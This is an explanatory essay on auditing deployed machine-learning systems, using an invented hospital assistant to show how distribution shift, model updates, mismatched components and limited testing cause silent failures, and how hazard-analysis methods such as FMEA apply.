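# How deployed machine-learning systems fail in unfamiliar contexts, and what a system-level audit must cover

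## What a deployed machine-learning system is, and what auditing one means

Machine learning is a way of making software in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The fitted program, called a model, maps inputs to outputs. Hospitals, banks and websites usually deploy a model as part of a system, which also includes everything that shapes the model's inputs, acts on its outputs or supervises it, including people. Auditing such a system means judging, in a structured way, whether the evidence supports stated claims about the whole system.

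Definitions of a machine-learning system differ in how much they include. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) counts only the machine-learning components of a larger piece of software. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adds the data pipelines, services and infrastructure around those components. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) has the widest definition, a software process that runs on physical hardware under the direction of people who work in an institution. According to the paper, examining any one of these parts alone could give a flawed understanding of the whole. The widest definition suits auditing because the outcome for a patient or a loan applicant depends on all of these parts together.

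### A hospital assistant

Take an invented example. A hospital wants to notice sooner which patients on its general adult wards are getting worse, and installs an assistant with five parts:

1. A record retriever, ordinary software that collects the patient's latest notes, readings and laboratory results.
2. A risk score, a small model trained on the hospital's past patients. It turns the readings into an estimated probability that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours.
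3. A hosted language model, a text-generating model that an outside supplier runs on its own computers. It receives the notes and the score and produces a short summary with a recommendation.
4. An output filter, which blocks any summary that contains another patient's name or a drug dose absent from the record.
5. A nurse, who reads the summary and decides whether to call a doctor.

A component boundary is any point where one part of the system passes data or control to another. The risk score passes a number to the language model at one boundary, and the filter passes a text to the nurse at another. Each software part also has a version, which is its code, trained weights and settings at a given time. The hospital decides when to change the version of the risk score, while the supplier decides this for the language model. Nurses are also part of the system, and a new training leaflet changes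 that part without changing any version number.

Context is the set of conditions of use that affect whether an output is right: population, place, equipment, instructions, time and purpose. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) suggests defining it through questions such as what the task is, for whom, when and where it takes place, why people do it and how they measure it. Some contexts include a wider range of conditions than others. Tan and colleagues compare a cleaning robot in a flat with one in a park. The park robot has to handle weather, seasons and uneven ground, so it can fail in more ways.

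A failure mode is a describable way in which a component or system can fail to do what people require of it. One example is "the retriever returns another patient's notes", which an engineer can write a check for. Silent failures are harder to catch because the system keeps running and reports no error while its outputs are wrong.

### Three failures in which every part passes its own checks

The hospital extends the assistant to its maternity ward. Pregnancy changes the normal range of heart rate and blood pressure, but the developers trained the risk score on patients who were not pregnant, so readings that were harmless in those patients can be warning signs here. The retriever fetches the right record, and the score still reaches its published accuracy on its test set, which contains only general-ward patients. The summary repeats the score correctly, the filter finds nothing to block,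 and the nurse acts on a reassuring text. The system fails because the context is unfamiliar, even though no component has changed.

Researchers usually describe such a change as a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. If *x* is the readings, *y* the outcome, P₁ the distribution in the general wards and P₂ the distribution in the maternity ward, the shift is P₁(*x*, *y*) ≠ P₂(*x*, *y*). It is a covariate shift if only the mix of readings differs, so that P₁(*x*) ≠ P₂(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays fixed. It is concept drift if the mix stays fixed but the same readings now go with a different chance of deterioration, so that P₁(*y* | *x*) ≠ P₂(*y* | *x*). The maternity ward involves both, and Groh holds that most real shifts are mixed. Groh also objects to the vocabulary, arguing that a distribution shift is a symptom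 and the cause lies in how people create, collect and select the data. This matters in practice because a monitor that compares the readings from the two wards could detect a change in the readings but would miss pure concept drift, and in neither case would it show that the new patients are pregnant.

A change of version can do similar damage on the original wards. The supplier replaces the language model with a newer one that scores better on the supplier's summarising tests. The old version put the advice to call a doctor in the top line, but the new one opens with the patient's history and puts the advice last. Busy nurses read the top line first, as their leaflet taught them to, so they miss the advice, and a patient who would have seen a doctor under the old version does not. A case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. Correcting a model's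 input can also cause harm. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model fitted to a badly calibrated input signal. When another team silently corrects the signal, the model's behaviour suddenly changes because it had adapted to the error.

Parts can also be mismatched from the first day. Suppose one patient's risk score is 0.30, which is accurate because about 30 in 100 past patients with that score deteriorated. A different team wrote the language model's instructions, which describe the score as a risk level from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so the summary says "low risk". But on this ward 3 in 100 patients deteriorate on an ordinary day, so this patient's risk is ten times the average. The summary follows the instructions, the filter has no rule against the word "low", and the nurse has no reason to doubt it. Sculley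 and colleagues had listed this as a warning sign: components exchange bare numbers with no information about what they mean or how to use them. The nurse needed "low" to mean low for this ward, which was an unstated requirement because nobody had written it down or tested for it.

All three failures are silent. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a patient deteriorating while the nurse believes they are safe. Whether harm follows may depend on something as small as whether a doctor passes the bed.

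### Testing and auditing

Testing means observing behaviour under stated conditions. If the hospital runs the risk score on 5,000 old records and counts how many deteriorating patients it flagged, the result describes only how that score performed on those records. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed the literature on auditing robustness, which is whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change. They stress that good results under one type of change do not establish good behaviour under another. In their account, an audit has the wider task of judging whether the collected evidence is adequate for a stated claim, and of stating the limits of that judgement.

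Suppose the hospital claims that its assistant brings at least 90 in 100 deteriorating patients to a nurse's attention, and the test showed that the risk score flagged 92 in 100. An auditor can accept that result and still find the claim unsupported, because the test covered only the score, while the claim is about what a nurse notices three component boundaries later. To assess the claim, the auditor would need evidence from the ward about which summaries nurses saw, which calls they made, and what happened to the patients. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out their claims, their evidence, and the arguments that link the two, and Brundage and colleagues recommended this approach in 2020 as a basis for auditing AI. The hospital has no argument linking its test result to its claim.

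*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake an abstraction error, which means examining one component in isolation and treating the result as sufficient for a conclusion about the whole. The paper is about companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, but the same error can occur in a hospital. The paper also distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or property is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, though an audit may combine the two. It cautions that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and user behaviour change. A finding about the hospital assistant would have to name the wards and the language-model version for which it holds.

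Much of an auditor's evidence has to come from records. A trace is a record of the steps, inputs, outputs and component versions behind one result. For the patient with a score of 0.30, it would contain the risk score's numerical output, the instructions sent to the language model, the version that ran, and the words on the nurse's screen. Without a trace, an investigator has only the words on the screen. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues used the broader term audit trail for a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. They considered audit trails immature in AI, cited commercial aircraft's flight data recorders as a precedent, and recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on requirements for safety-critical uses.

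### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for one input), and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own evaluations. The paper does not list logs, but Owotogbe and colleagues count them among the evidence for a robustness audit. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, so an auditor may have a model's full documentation but be unable to query it, or have its weights without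 any documentation.

On the hospital's three failures, an auditor would learn different things from each kind of access:

| Failure | Querying the assistant | Inspecting a model's internals | Code, data, documents and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity ward | Wrong scores, if the auditor thinks of submitting maternity cases and knows how they ended | Which readings drive the score, but not that they mean something else on this ward | Training data without any pregnant patients |
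| Language-model update | A changed layout, if the auditor ran the same cases before the update | How the new version produces text, but not how nurses read it | The date of the update, and the leaflet about reading the top line first |
| "Low risk" at 0.30 | A puzzling summary, with no sign of which part caused it | A sound risk score | The definition of the score next to the instructions that misdescribe it |

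Documents and logs work well here because the faults lie between parts of the system, or between a part and its surroundings. For a fault inside a model, access to the model's internals could easily be more useful than documents and logs. Casper and colleagues describe how white-box access lets auditors search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, and how further training can bring out dormant harmful abilities. A leaflet would not reveal these inputs or abilities.

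They object, among other things, that black-box access keeps auditors from studying an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, and that developers who know the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because queries are easy to repeat, yield concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and give results that are faithful to how it would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be enough. But the results are faithful only to the parts of the system that the queries reach. Queries sent straight to the hospital's language model bypass the retriever, the score and the filter, and even queries to the complete software don't test what the nurse does.

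Access also depends on who the auditor is. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees everything. In the example, the hospital can inspect the internals of the risk score it trained but can only query the supplier's language model. The supplier can inspect the language model's internals but has never observed the ward. Suppliers have reason to be cautious about granting access, because weights and trade secrets can leak. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that let auditors run analyses without copying the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality terms like those of financial auditors.

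### Where the problem comes from

Some of the early warnings came from engineers who had to keep such systems running. Sculley and colleagues at Google, who were concerned with maintenance, borrowed the term "technical debt" for the long-term problems caused by developing software quickly. They argued that machine learning builds up this debt at the level of the system, where the usual fixes to code do not remove it. Five years later, Brundage and colleagues asked how outsiders could check what developers claim about their systems, and proposed mechanisms including third-party audits, audit trails and interpretability.

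Interpretability is research into how and why a model works. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues expected it to become a key component of audits in sensitive domains in the longer term, and they expected that some applications would have to wait until auditors could form an adequate picture of the model's behaviour. They thought a long record of good performance might make interpretability unnecessary in some cases. To be useful, they wrote, an explanation must give its user enough insight into how the model makes predictions and must be faithful to what the model actually does. Faithfulness is difficult to check because researchers have no independent account of the model's behaviour to compare the explanation with. If they could reliably anticipate that behaviour, they would not need the explanation. Brundage and colleagues warned that, without enough rigour, interpretability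 could produce misleading explanations that support unjustified trust.

In the hospital assistant, even a faithful explanation of a single model can miss the fault. A single-model explanation shows why one model gave an output, for example by ranking the inputs that influenced it. For the patient at 0.30, the ranking might put breathing rate first and a blood result second, and be correct in every detail. An auditor who checked only that explanation would pass the assistant, because the risk score was not at fault. The auditor needs the trace to find the faulty step, which was the instructions that turned 0.30 into "low risk".

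## Why tests of a model do not settle how the system behaves

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. The result estimates how often the model will be wrong on further cases from that source. Applying this estimate to a deployed system requires assuming that the cases in use resemble the test cases, that models with equal test scores also behave alike outside the test, that the components around the model do not change, and that the test included enough cases of every kind that matters. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the test result is correct.

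### Changes in the data

Let L(f(*x*), *y*) be 1 if a model f gives the wrong output for readings *x* and outcome *y*, and 0 if it gives the right one. The model's error rate in use is then

R₂(f) = Σ P₂(*x*) · P₂(*y* | *x*) · L(f(*x*), *y*)

where the sum runs over all combinations of readings and outcomes. A held-out test estimates R₁(f), the same sum with P₁ in place of P₂. The two can differ because of covariate shift, which changes P(*x*), or concept drift, which changes P(*y* | *x*). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

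A monitor that compares current inputs with earlier ones doesn't need outcome data, but it misses pure concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Monitoring the model's outputs as well does not help. The model computes its scores and confidence values from the inputs, so their distribution also stays the same, however much the outcomes have changed.

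The true outcomes, which researchers call labels, often arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. To test what monitors can detect before labels arrive, Solozobov altered a dataset of 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club and ran four monitors on it. They tracked the borrowers' features, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence. When the alteration changed only the relation between features and repayment, none of the four monitors' readings changed in any period. This follows from the design, since the monitors never use repayment data, and Solozobov presents it as confirmation of a structural limit.

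The monitors did respond when Solozobov altered the borrowers' features, but that does not show that a model has got worse. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in operation. In the loan data, ordinary drift over 11 years alone pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later periods.

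Estimating the new error rate is harder still. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that for an arbitrary model, old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine the new accuracy only if they also determine P₂(*y* | *x*), which requires an assumption about the shift. An invented example shows why. A hospital uses a rule that flags every patient with a high reading. On the old ward, 20 of 100 patients deteriorate. Of these 20, 16 have a high reading, as do 16 of the 80 who stay well, so the rule produces 4 misses and 16 false alarms, or 20 errors in total.

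On a new ward, 50 of 100 patients have a high reading. If each reading carries the same chance of deterioration as before, the rule makes about 28 errors, because 25 of the high readings are false alarms and about 3 patients with normal readings deteriorate. If instead the ward just has more sick patients, and 80% of sick patients and 20% of well patients still have high readings, then 50 patients are sick and the rule makes 20 errors. The readings are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which assumption holds. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which any method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

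Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a model's error rate on new cases. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method, like all others, must fail on some shifts. Auditors can still use such an estimate, provided they state in the report which kind of shift they are assuming.

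Sometimes there is no earlier relation between inputs and outcomes to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a change in P(*y* | *x*) break down where the two datasets cover different inputs. If a maternity patient has a combination of readings that never occurred on the general wards, the general-ward distribution P₁(*y* | *x*) is undefined for that combination. The hospital cannot say that the meaning of these readings has changed, because it has no record of what they meant before.

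A test for concept drift therefore needs fresh outcomes, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes as costly and slow to obtain. The paper suggests approximating them with labels from rules of thumb, knowledge bases or other models. The hospital learns within 24 hours whether a patient deteriorated, but treatment can make that outcome misleading. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents deterioration, the record shows a false alarm.

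### Many models with one test score

Even a good match between test data and real cases leaves a gap in what a test score can establish about other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the set F of all models that a training pipeline, the procedure that turns data into a trained model, could return. Within it lies a set of models whose error on the training distribution is close to the best achievable:

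F* = { f in F : R₁(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Here R_min is the lowest error any model in F reaches, and ε is a difference too small to matter. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many models. Underspecification causes problems in deployment if the models in F* behave differently on cases unlike the training data.

Training searches for a model with low R₁, and the held-out test checks that R₁ is low, so neither step provides a basis for choosing one member of F* over another. The member that training produces depends on details that developers choose for convenience or leave to chance, such as the step size of the search or the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights. F* may contain a model that would work well on the maternity ward, but the pipeline does not select for it.

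D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore fix only that difference, and many pairs of β and D fit them equally well. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the model gives the largest share of the population infected at one time as 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. Two pairs with the same early growth give very different peaks:

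| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.10 | 30% |

A forecaster who tested both on more data from the early weeks would find no difference between them. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D where the fitting procedure happened to start. Epidemiologists address this by using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, and by testing models in forecasting scenarios.

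The same paper includes a mathematical result about a simple neural network whose first layer consists of random weights that stay fixed during training. For very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random weights have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data, yet a small shift of the inputs can triple the error of one and hardly affect the other. The shift is a worst case, chosen using one network's weights, so the result shows that such weaknesses exist but gives little indication of how often a hospital would encounter one. To investigate that, D'Amour and colleagues ran experiments on image, language and medical models. Retraining with small changes, such as a new seed, kept the ordinary score nearly constant but changed the results under unusual conditions.

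They distinguish underspecification, in which equally accurate models fail differently, from a structural mismatch between the training data and the use. As an example of a mismatch, they cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so every accurate model would tend to use them, and all such models would fail alike on unmarked skin. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on designing products around machine learning, maintains that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Both can be true of the same set of models, which may share the errors they learn from the data and differ where the data do not determine their behavior.

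Stable accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence to an auditor that the system's behaviour is stable. If the hospital retrains its risk score every month, it may install a different member of F* even when the accuracy stays the same, so a check of last month's model on unusual patients does not automatically apply to this month's.

### Changing one part changes others

In ordinary software, engineers can often replace one module without re-examining the rest, because a specification defines what the module must do for the others. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning undermines this practice. Developers use it in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules without relying on data, so they have no complete specification to check the model against. The model also mixes its inputs together, which Sculley and colleagues call entanglement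 and sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose two sensors measure a patient's breathing rate with equal accuracy, and a model learns to combine them. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The hospital then replaces the first sensor with a cheaper one whose errors have four times the variance. After retraining, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, although the second sensor has not changed. A fault that makes the second sensor read 10 breaths too high used to raise the combined value by 5 and now raises it by 8, so an earlier test of that fault no longer applies. If the hospital leaves the weights alone, the error variance of the combined value rises to two and a half times its old level, and the added noise affects whatever uses that value.

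Changing a threshold can have the same kind of effect. Suppose the hospital saves money by requesting summaries only for patients whose risk score exceeds 0.10, and later lowers the threshold to 0.05 to catch more cases. Although the patient population hasn't changed, the language model now receives milder cases than anyone tested it on, and nurses receive more summaries and may read each one less carefully. In general, if one component turns *x* into *z* = g(*x*) and passes *z* to the next, a change in g changes P(*z*) even when P(*x*) is constant, which causes a distribution shift for everything downstream.

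Improving one component can make the whole system less accurate. Sculley and colleagues give the case of an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs the system combines. If three models vote and each is wrong on a different 10% of cases, the majority is always right, because no two models are wrong together. If one is then replaced with a model that is wrong on only 5% of cases, but a second model also gets all of those cases wrong, the majority will be wrong 5% of the time. Someone who tested the new model alone would find that it had half the error rate of the old one and would favor the replacement.

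*Fixes That Fail* (2021) explains how a more accurate upstream model can hurt a downstream model even after the downstream model is retrained. In one example, the upstream model assigns each case a position on a plane, and the downstream model separates the classes with a straight line. The improved positions are closer to the truth, but separating the classes now takes a more curved boundary, which the downstream model cannot draw. In another example, the downstream model can represent the right boundary, but that boundary has become more complex and there is too little training data to learn it.

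These effects are manageable if the people who make a change know who depends on it, but often they do not. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, the hospital's bed-planning office might read the risk scores from a log file and reserve an intensive-care bed for every patient above 0.20. If the developers then rescale the score and update the language model's instructions to match, all their tests of the assistant will pass, but the office will start reserving the wrong number of beds. The office's use of the scores may also create a feedback loop, because the beds affect patients' outcomes, which become the next training data.

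Compilers and similar tools can trace dependencies in code automatically. Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data dependencies. They recommend restricting access to a model's outputs, annotating data sources so that software can check who uses them, and keeping a frozen version of an input signal until someone has vetted its replacement. But a frozen version can go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money. These measures limit where a change can spread, but someone still has to test its effects on the parts of the system it can reach.

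### What a number of trials can establish

Suppose an auditor runs the complete assistant on 3,000 cases and finds no failures. If the failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.001, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For *n* cases without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases.

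The bound holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose 2% of real cases come from the maternity ward, the test included none of them, and the assistant fails on 30% of them. The true failure rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, six times the bound, even if the assistant never fails anywhere else. A million more trials on the general wards would not reveal these failures. A random sample of 3,000 real cases would have included about 60 from the maternity ward and produced about 18 failures.

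Drawing a random sample of real cases is difficult before deployment, because there are none yet. Groh observes that outside artificial settings such as games, people rarely have access to the full distribution of cases across places and times. *Planning for Mistakes* argues against treating a model's errors as random. A trained model usually makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, whereas a steel axle may break by chance. The chapter's hypothetical example is a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs. A detector would have exactly this accuracy if wheelchair users appeared in 1 image in 10,000 and it missed all of them but made no other errors.

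The number of configurations makes the problem worse. A modest system might have five model versions, four prompts (sets of written instructions for the language model), three indexes for its document search, and six tools that operators can switch on or off, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 3,840 configurations. Establishing the 1-in-1,000 bound separately for each would take 11.5 million clean trials, or 133 days of testing at one trial per second. A seventh optional tool would double the testing time. Sculley and colleagues had seen engineers treat configuration as an afterthought, although a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code.

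Most of these combinations may not need testing, because many faults involve only one or two settings. A tester can choose configurations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. In this example the minimum is 20 configurations, because the five model versions and four prompts alone form 20 pairs. Testing this much smaller set would catch a prompt that fails with one model version, provided that the test cases trigger the failure.

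Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings occur together. A model version, a prompt and the on or off position of one tool can combine in 40 ways, and 20 configurations can include at most half of them. How much this matters depends on how many settings a typical fault involves, which is an empirical question. Pairwise testing also does not replace the 3,000 trials, because one clean run in each configuration gives almost no information about a rare failure.

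### Reliable parts and unsafe wholes

Safety researchers described failures without a broken part long before engineers connected language models to hospital records. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, his premises are that nothing people build or operate is perfect, and that small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled if one event follows another with little slack or opportunity to intervene. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that gets past all the safeguards, even if such accidents are rare.

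The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. A nurse who trusts the top line of a summary is in a similar position.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that an accident can happen without any component failing. A component fails when it does not meet its requirements, and its reliability is the probability that it meets them over time under given conditions. Even a perfectly reliable component can therefore contribute to an accident if its requirements are wrong for the system around it. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on its descent to Mars. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded,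 which was normal for those legs. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its requirements stated, and switched off the engines. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

The same reasoning applies to a model's test score, which measures how well one component meets one requirement. The accurate score of 0.30 that became "low risk" is an example. Leveson also holds that a system can be safe with unreliable parts if its design keeps a component's failure from creating a hazard, so a poor test score does not show that the system is unsafe.

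Perrow's theory applies to only some failures and some systems. *Accidents, Normal* states that failures of single components are far more common than system accidents, and that the Bhopal, Chernobyl and space shuttle Challenger disasters came from large, avoidable mistakes. The entry includes hospitals among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but a piece of hospital software need not be one. On an ordinary day, a nurse who doubts a summary can open the patient's record, and this slack loosens the coupling.

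In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's two risk factors but reject his pessimism. They argue that he considered only redundancy as a way to improve safety, and redundancy does add complexity. For example, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also remove hazards, simplify, and separate parts from one another. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to designers who divided the airspace into sectors, limited and controlled the handover of aircraft between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Some protections do not depend on predicting causes, such as lifeboats, which a ship needs whatever might sink it.

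This is the best argument for modular design, and part of it applies to machine learning. The hospital can limit what passes between components, attach a definition to every number, and keep other offices from reading the scores. It can also give nurses a way to summon a doctor that works whatever the assistant recommends. Entanglement inside a model is harder to remove, because the model's accuracy comes from combining its inputs. Modular design also sacrifices some function and efficiency. Dulac and colleagues note that people build tightly coupled systems to gain both, and that how much risk to accept in return is a moral and political question as well as a technical one.

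### Narrower use and broader training

An operator can restrict the system to the contexts that the tests covered instead of trying to test every context. *Planning for Mistakes* describes how driverless trains do this by running on separate, fenced tracks, with platform doors that open only when a train is in the station, so that the obstacle detector rarely encounters an obstacle. Software can also reject images that are too dark or blurred and hand over to a backup. The hospital could set the assistant not to score anyone on the maternity ward. That would remove the 2% of traffic with a 30% failure rate, and the bound from the 3,000 trials would apply to the rest. It would also spare maternity patients false reassurance from the assistant, though they would get no help from it.

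The restriction works only as well as the check that enforces it. A rule based on the ward would let through a pregnant woman on a general ward with a broken leg. A check for unusual readings would also let her through if her readings were ordinary for the general wards but meant something different in pregnancy. An operator also can't exclude a context by name until somebody has thought of it.

Developers can also train on so wide a range of cases that few contexts remain unfamiliar. Including maternity patients in the training data would directly address the gap in P₁(*x*), but the model would still lack information about a leaflet that the hospital printed last week, or about what "low risk" means on one ward. Underspecification can also survive broad training. D'Amour and colleagues found it in image models, including one that had learned from about 300 million images before its final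 training. However, evidence from one image model in 2020 does not establish how much broader training helps the language models that hospitals might use now.

Broader data help most when they include the variable that explains a shift. Let *c* record whether a patient is pregnant. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) · P(*c* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the two values of *c*. If more of the patients with a given set of readings are pregnant than before, P(*y* | *x*) changes, even though P(*y* | *x*, *c*) may be exactly what it was. A monitor that tracks only the readings can miss this as concept drift. If it also tracks pregnancy, the same change becomes a covariate shift, which it can detect without waiting for outcomes, and a model that receives *c* as an input can adjust its score. The hospital can do this for pregnancy because its staff know that pregnancy matters. When the relevant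 condition is one that nobody records, the hospital has to wait for the outcomes.

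## Listing failures before deployment

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants use hazard analysis to try to work out how a system could fail before anyone depends on it. They list what could go wrong, what would follow and what would prevent it. A hospital could do the same for its assistant while the design can still be changed cheaply, instead of waiting for outcomes from the wards. But these methods come from fields where engineers can usually state what each part is supposed to do, and nobody can fully state this for a learned component.

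### Why the list is never complete

The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that outputs vary smoothly, so an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. If 2% of past patients deteriorated at 16 breaths a minute and 10% at 24, a score of 6% at 20 breaths looks reasonable. But no document specifies the right score for a patient who breathes 20 times a minute despite a sedative that slows breathing.

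An analyst can still list "the score is wrong" as a failure mode, but can't say which patients it will be wrong for. Errors tend to cluster in groups that nobody has named, like the wheelchair users whom the hypothetical train's detector missed. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs can miss such groups too. The National Academies explain that deep-learning models learn to represent only the aspects of the data that their training task requires. If a new kind of case differs in some other aspect, the model can represent it just as it would a familiar case.

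The same error can also be trivial or serious depending on how the system is used. Tan and colleagues give the example of software that scores pupils' writing slightly inaccurately. This matters little for feedback on ungraded homework, but in a national exam a pupil can miss out on a university place because of it. They warn that if an assessment framework discusses risk only in the abstract, each assessor has to define it, and the resulting assessments may be incomplete and inconsistent.

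Some failures are already known when the analysis begins. The assistant has a filter for drug doses because its developers knew that language models can invent them. Other failures could be foreseen from the design documents, but nobody has worked them out. Hazard analysis is most useful for these. The "low risk" summary was one of them, since the definition of the score and the instructions that misdescribed it were both on file. A third group can't be foreseen from the design documents because the decisive fact isn't in them. No document about the assistant mentions the bed-planning office that reads its log file, or a group of patients for whom the risk score is wrong.

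### Working forward from a component

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take one component at a time and reason from its possible failures to their effects. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The analysts list what the component has to do and how each function can go wrong. For each failure mode, they give separate ratings from 1 to 10 for the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause, and the chance that existing controls will miss the failure. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which determines what to fix first.

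Suppose the hospital's retriever finds notes and blood results through an index, a searchable copy of the patient records. A scheduler refreshes the index every hour by building a new copy and switching to it. The assistant uses the index twice for each summary, first to get blood results for the risk score and about 30 seconds later to get notes and results for the language model. An FMEA of the index might include these rows, with invented ratings:

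| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | Severity × likelihood × missed detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refresh does not run | Summaries omit recent results | Full disk | Alarm if the index is over two hours old | 8 × 3 × 2 | 48 |
| The refresh leaves out some wards | Summaries for those wards omit recent results | Job runs out of time | Monthly count of records | 8 × 2 × 5 | 80 |
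| The index returns another patient's note | The summary describes the wrong patient | Mixed-up identifiers | Output filter checks names | 9 × 1 × 4 | 36 |

The analysis has identified a failure that would not set off the alarm. If the refresh leaves out some wards, the index as a whole still looks new. Counting the records after every refresh would fix this with little effort. However, the failure's ranking is sensitive to a single rating. An analyst who trusted the monthly count more, and rated missed detection at 2 instead of 5, would get a priority of 32 and move this failure from the top of the list to the bottom.

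The table omits a hazard that arises when the index works as designed. A refresh finishes at 14:00, the laboratory files a dangerous potassium result at 14:10, and at 14:40 a nurse reads a summary based on yesterday's normal result. This delay counts as a failure mode if the analyst defined the function as "supply the patient's latest results", but not if the definition was "supply the record as of the last hourly refresh". A related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), makes such omissions less likely because analysts combine each component with guidewords. *Planning for Mistakes* lists "more", "less", "late" and "before" among these guidewords. "Late" could have led the analyst to the potassium result, provided that somebody asked who would receive it late.

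### Working back from a harm

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a failure of the whole system down to the events that could produce it. Analysts join events with an "and" gate if all of them must happen, and with an "or" gate if any one is enough. Events that they do not break down any further are called basic events.

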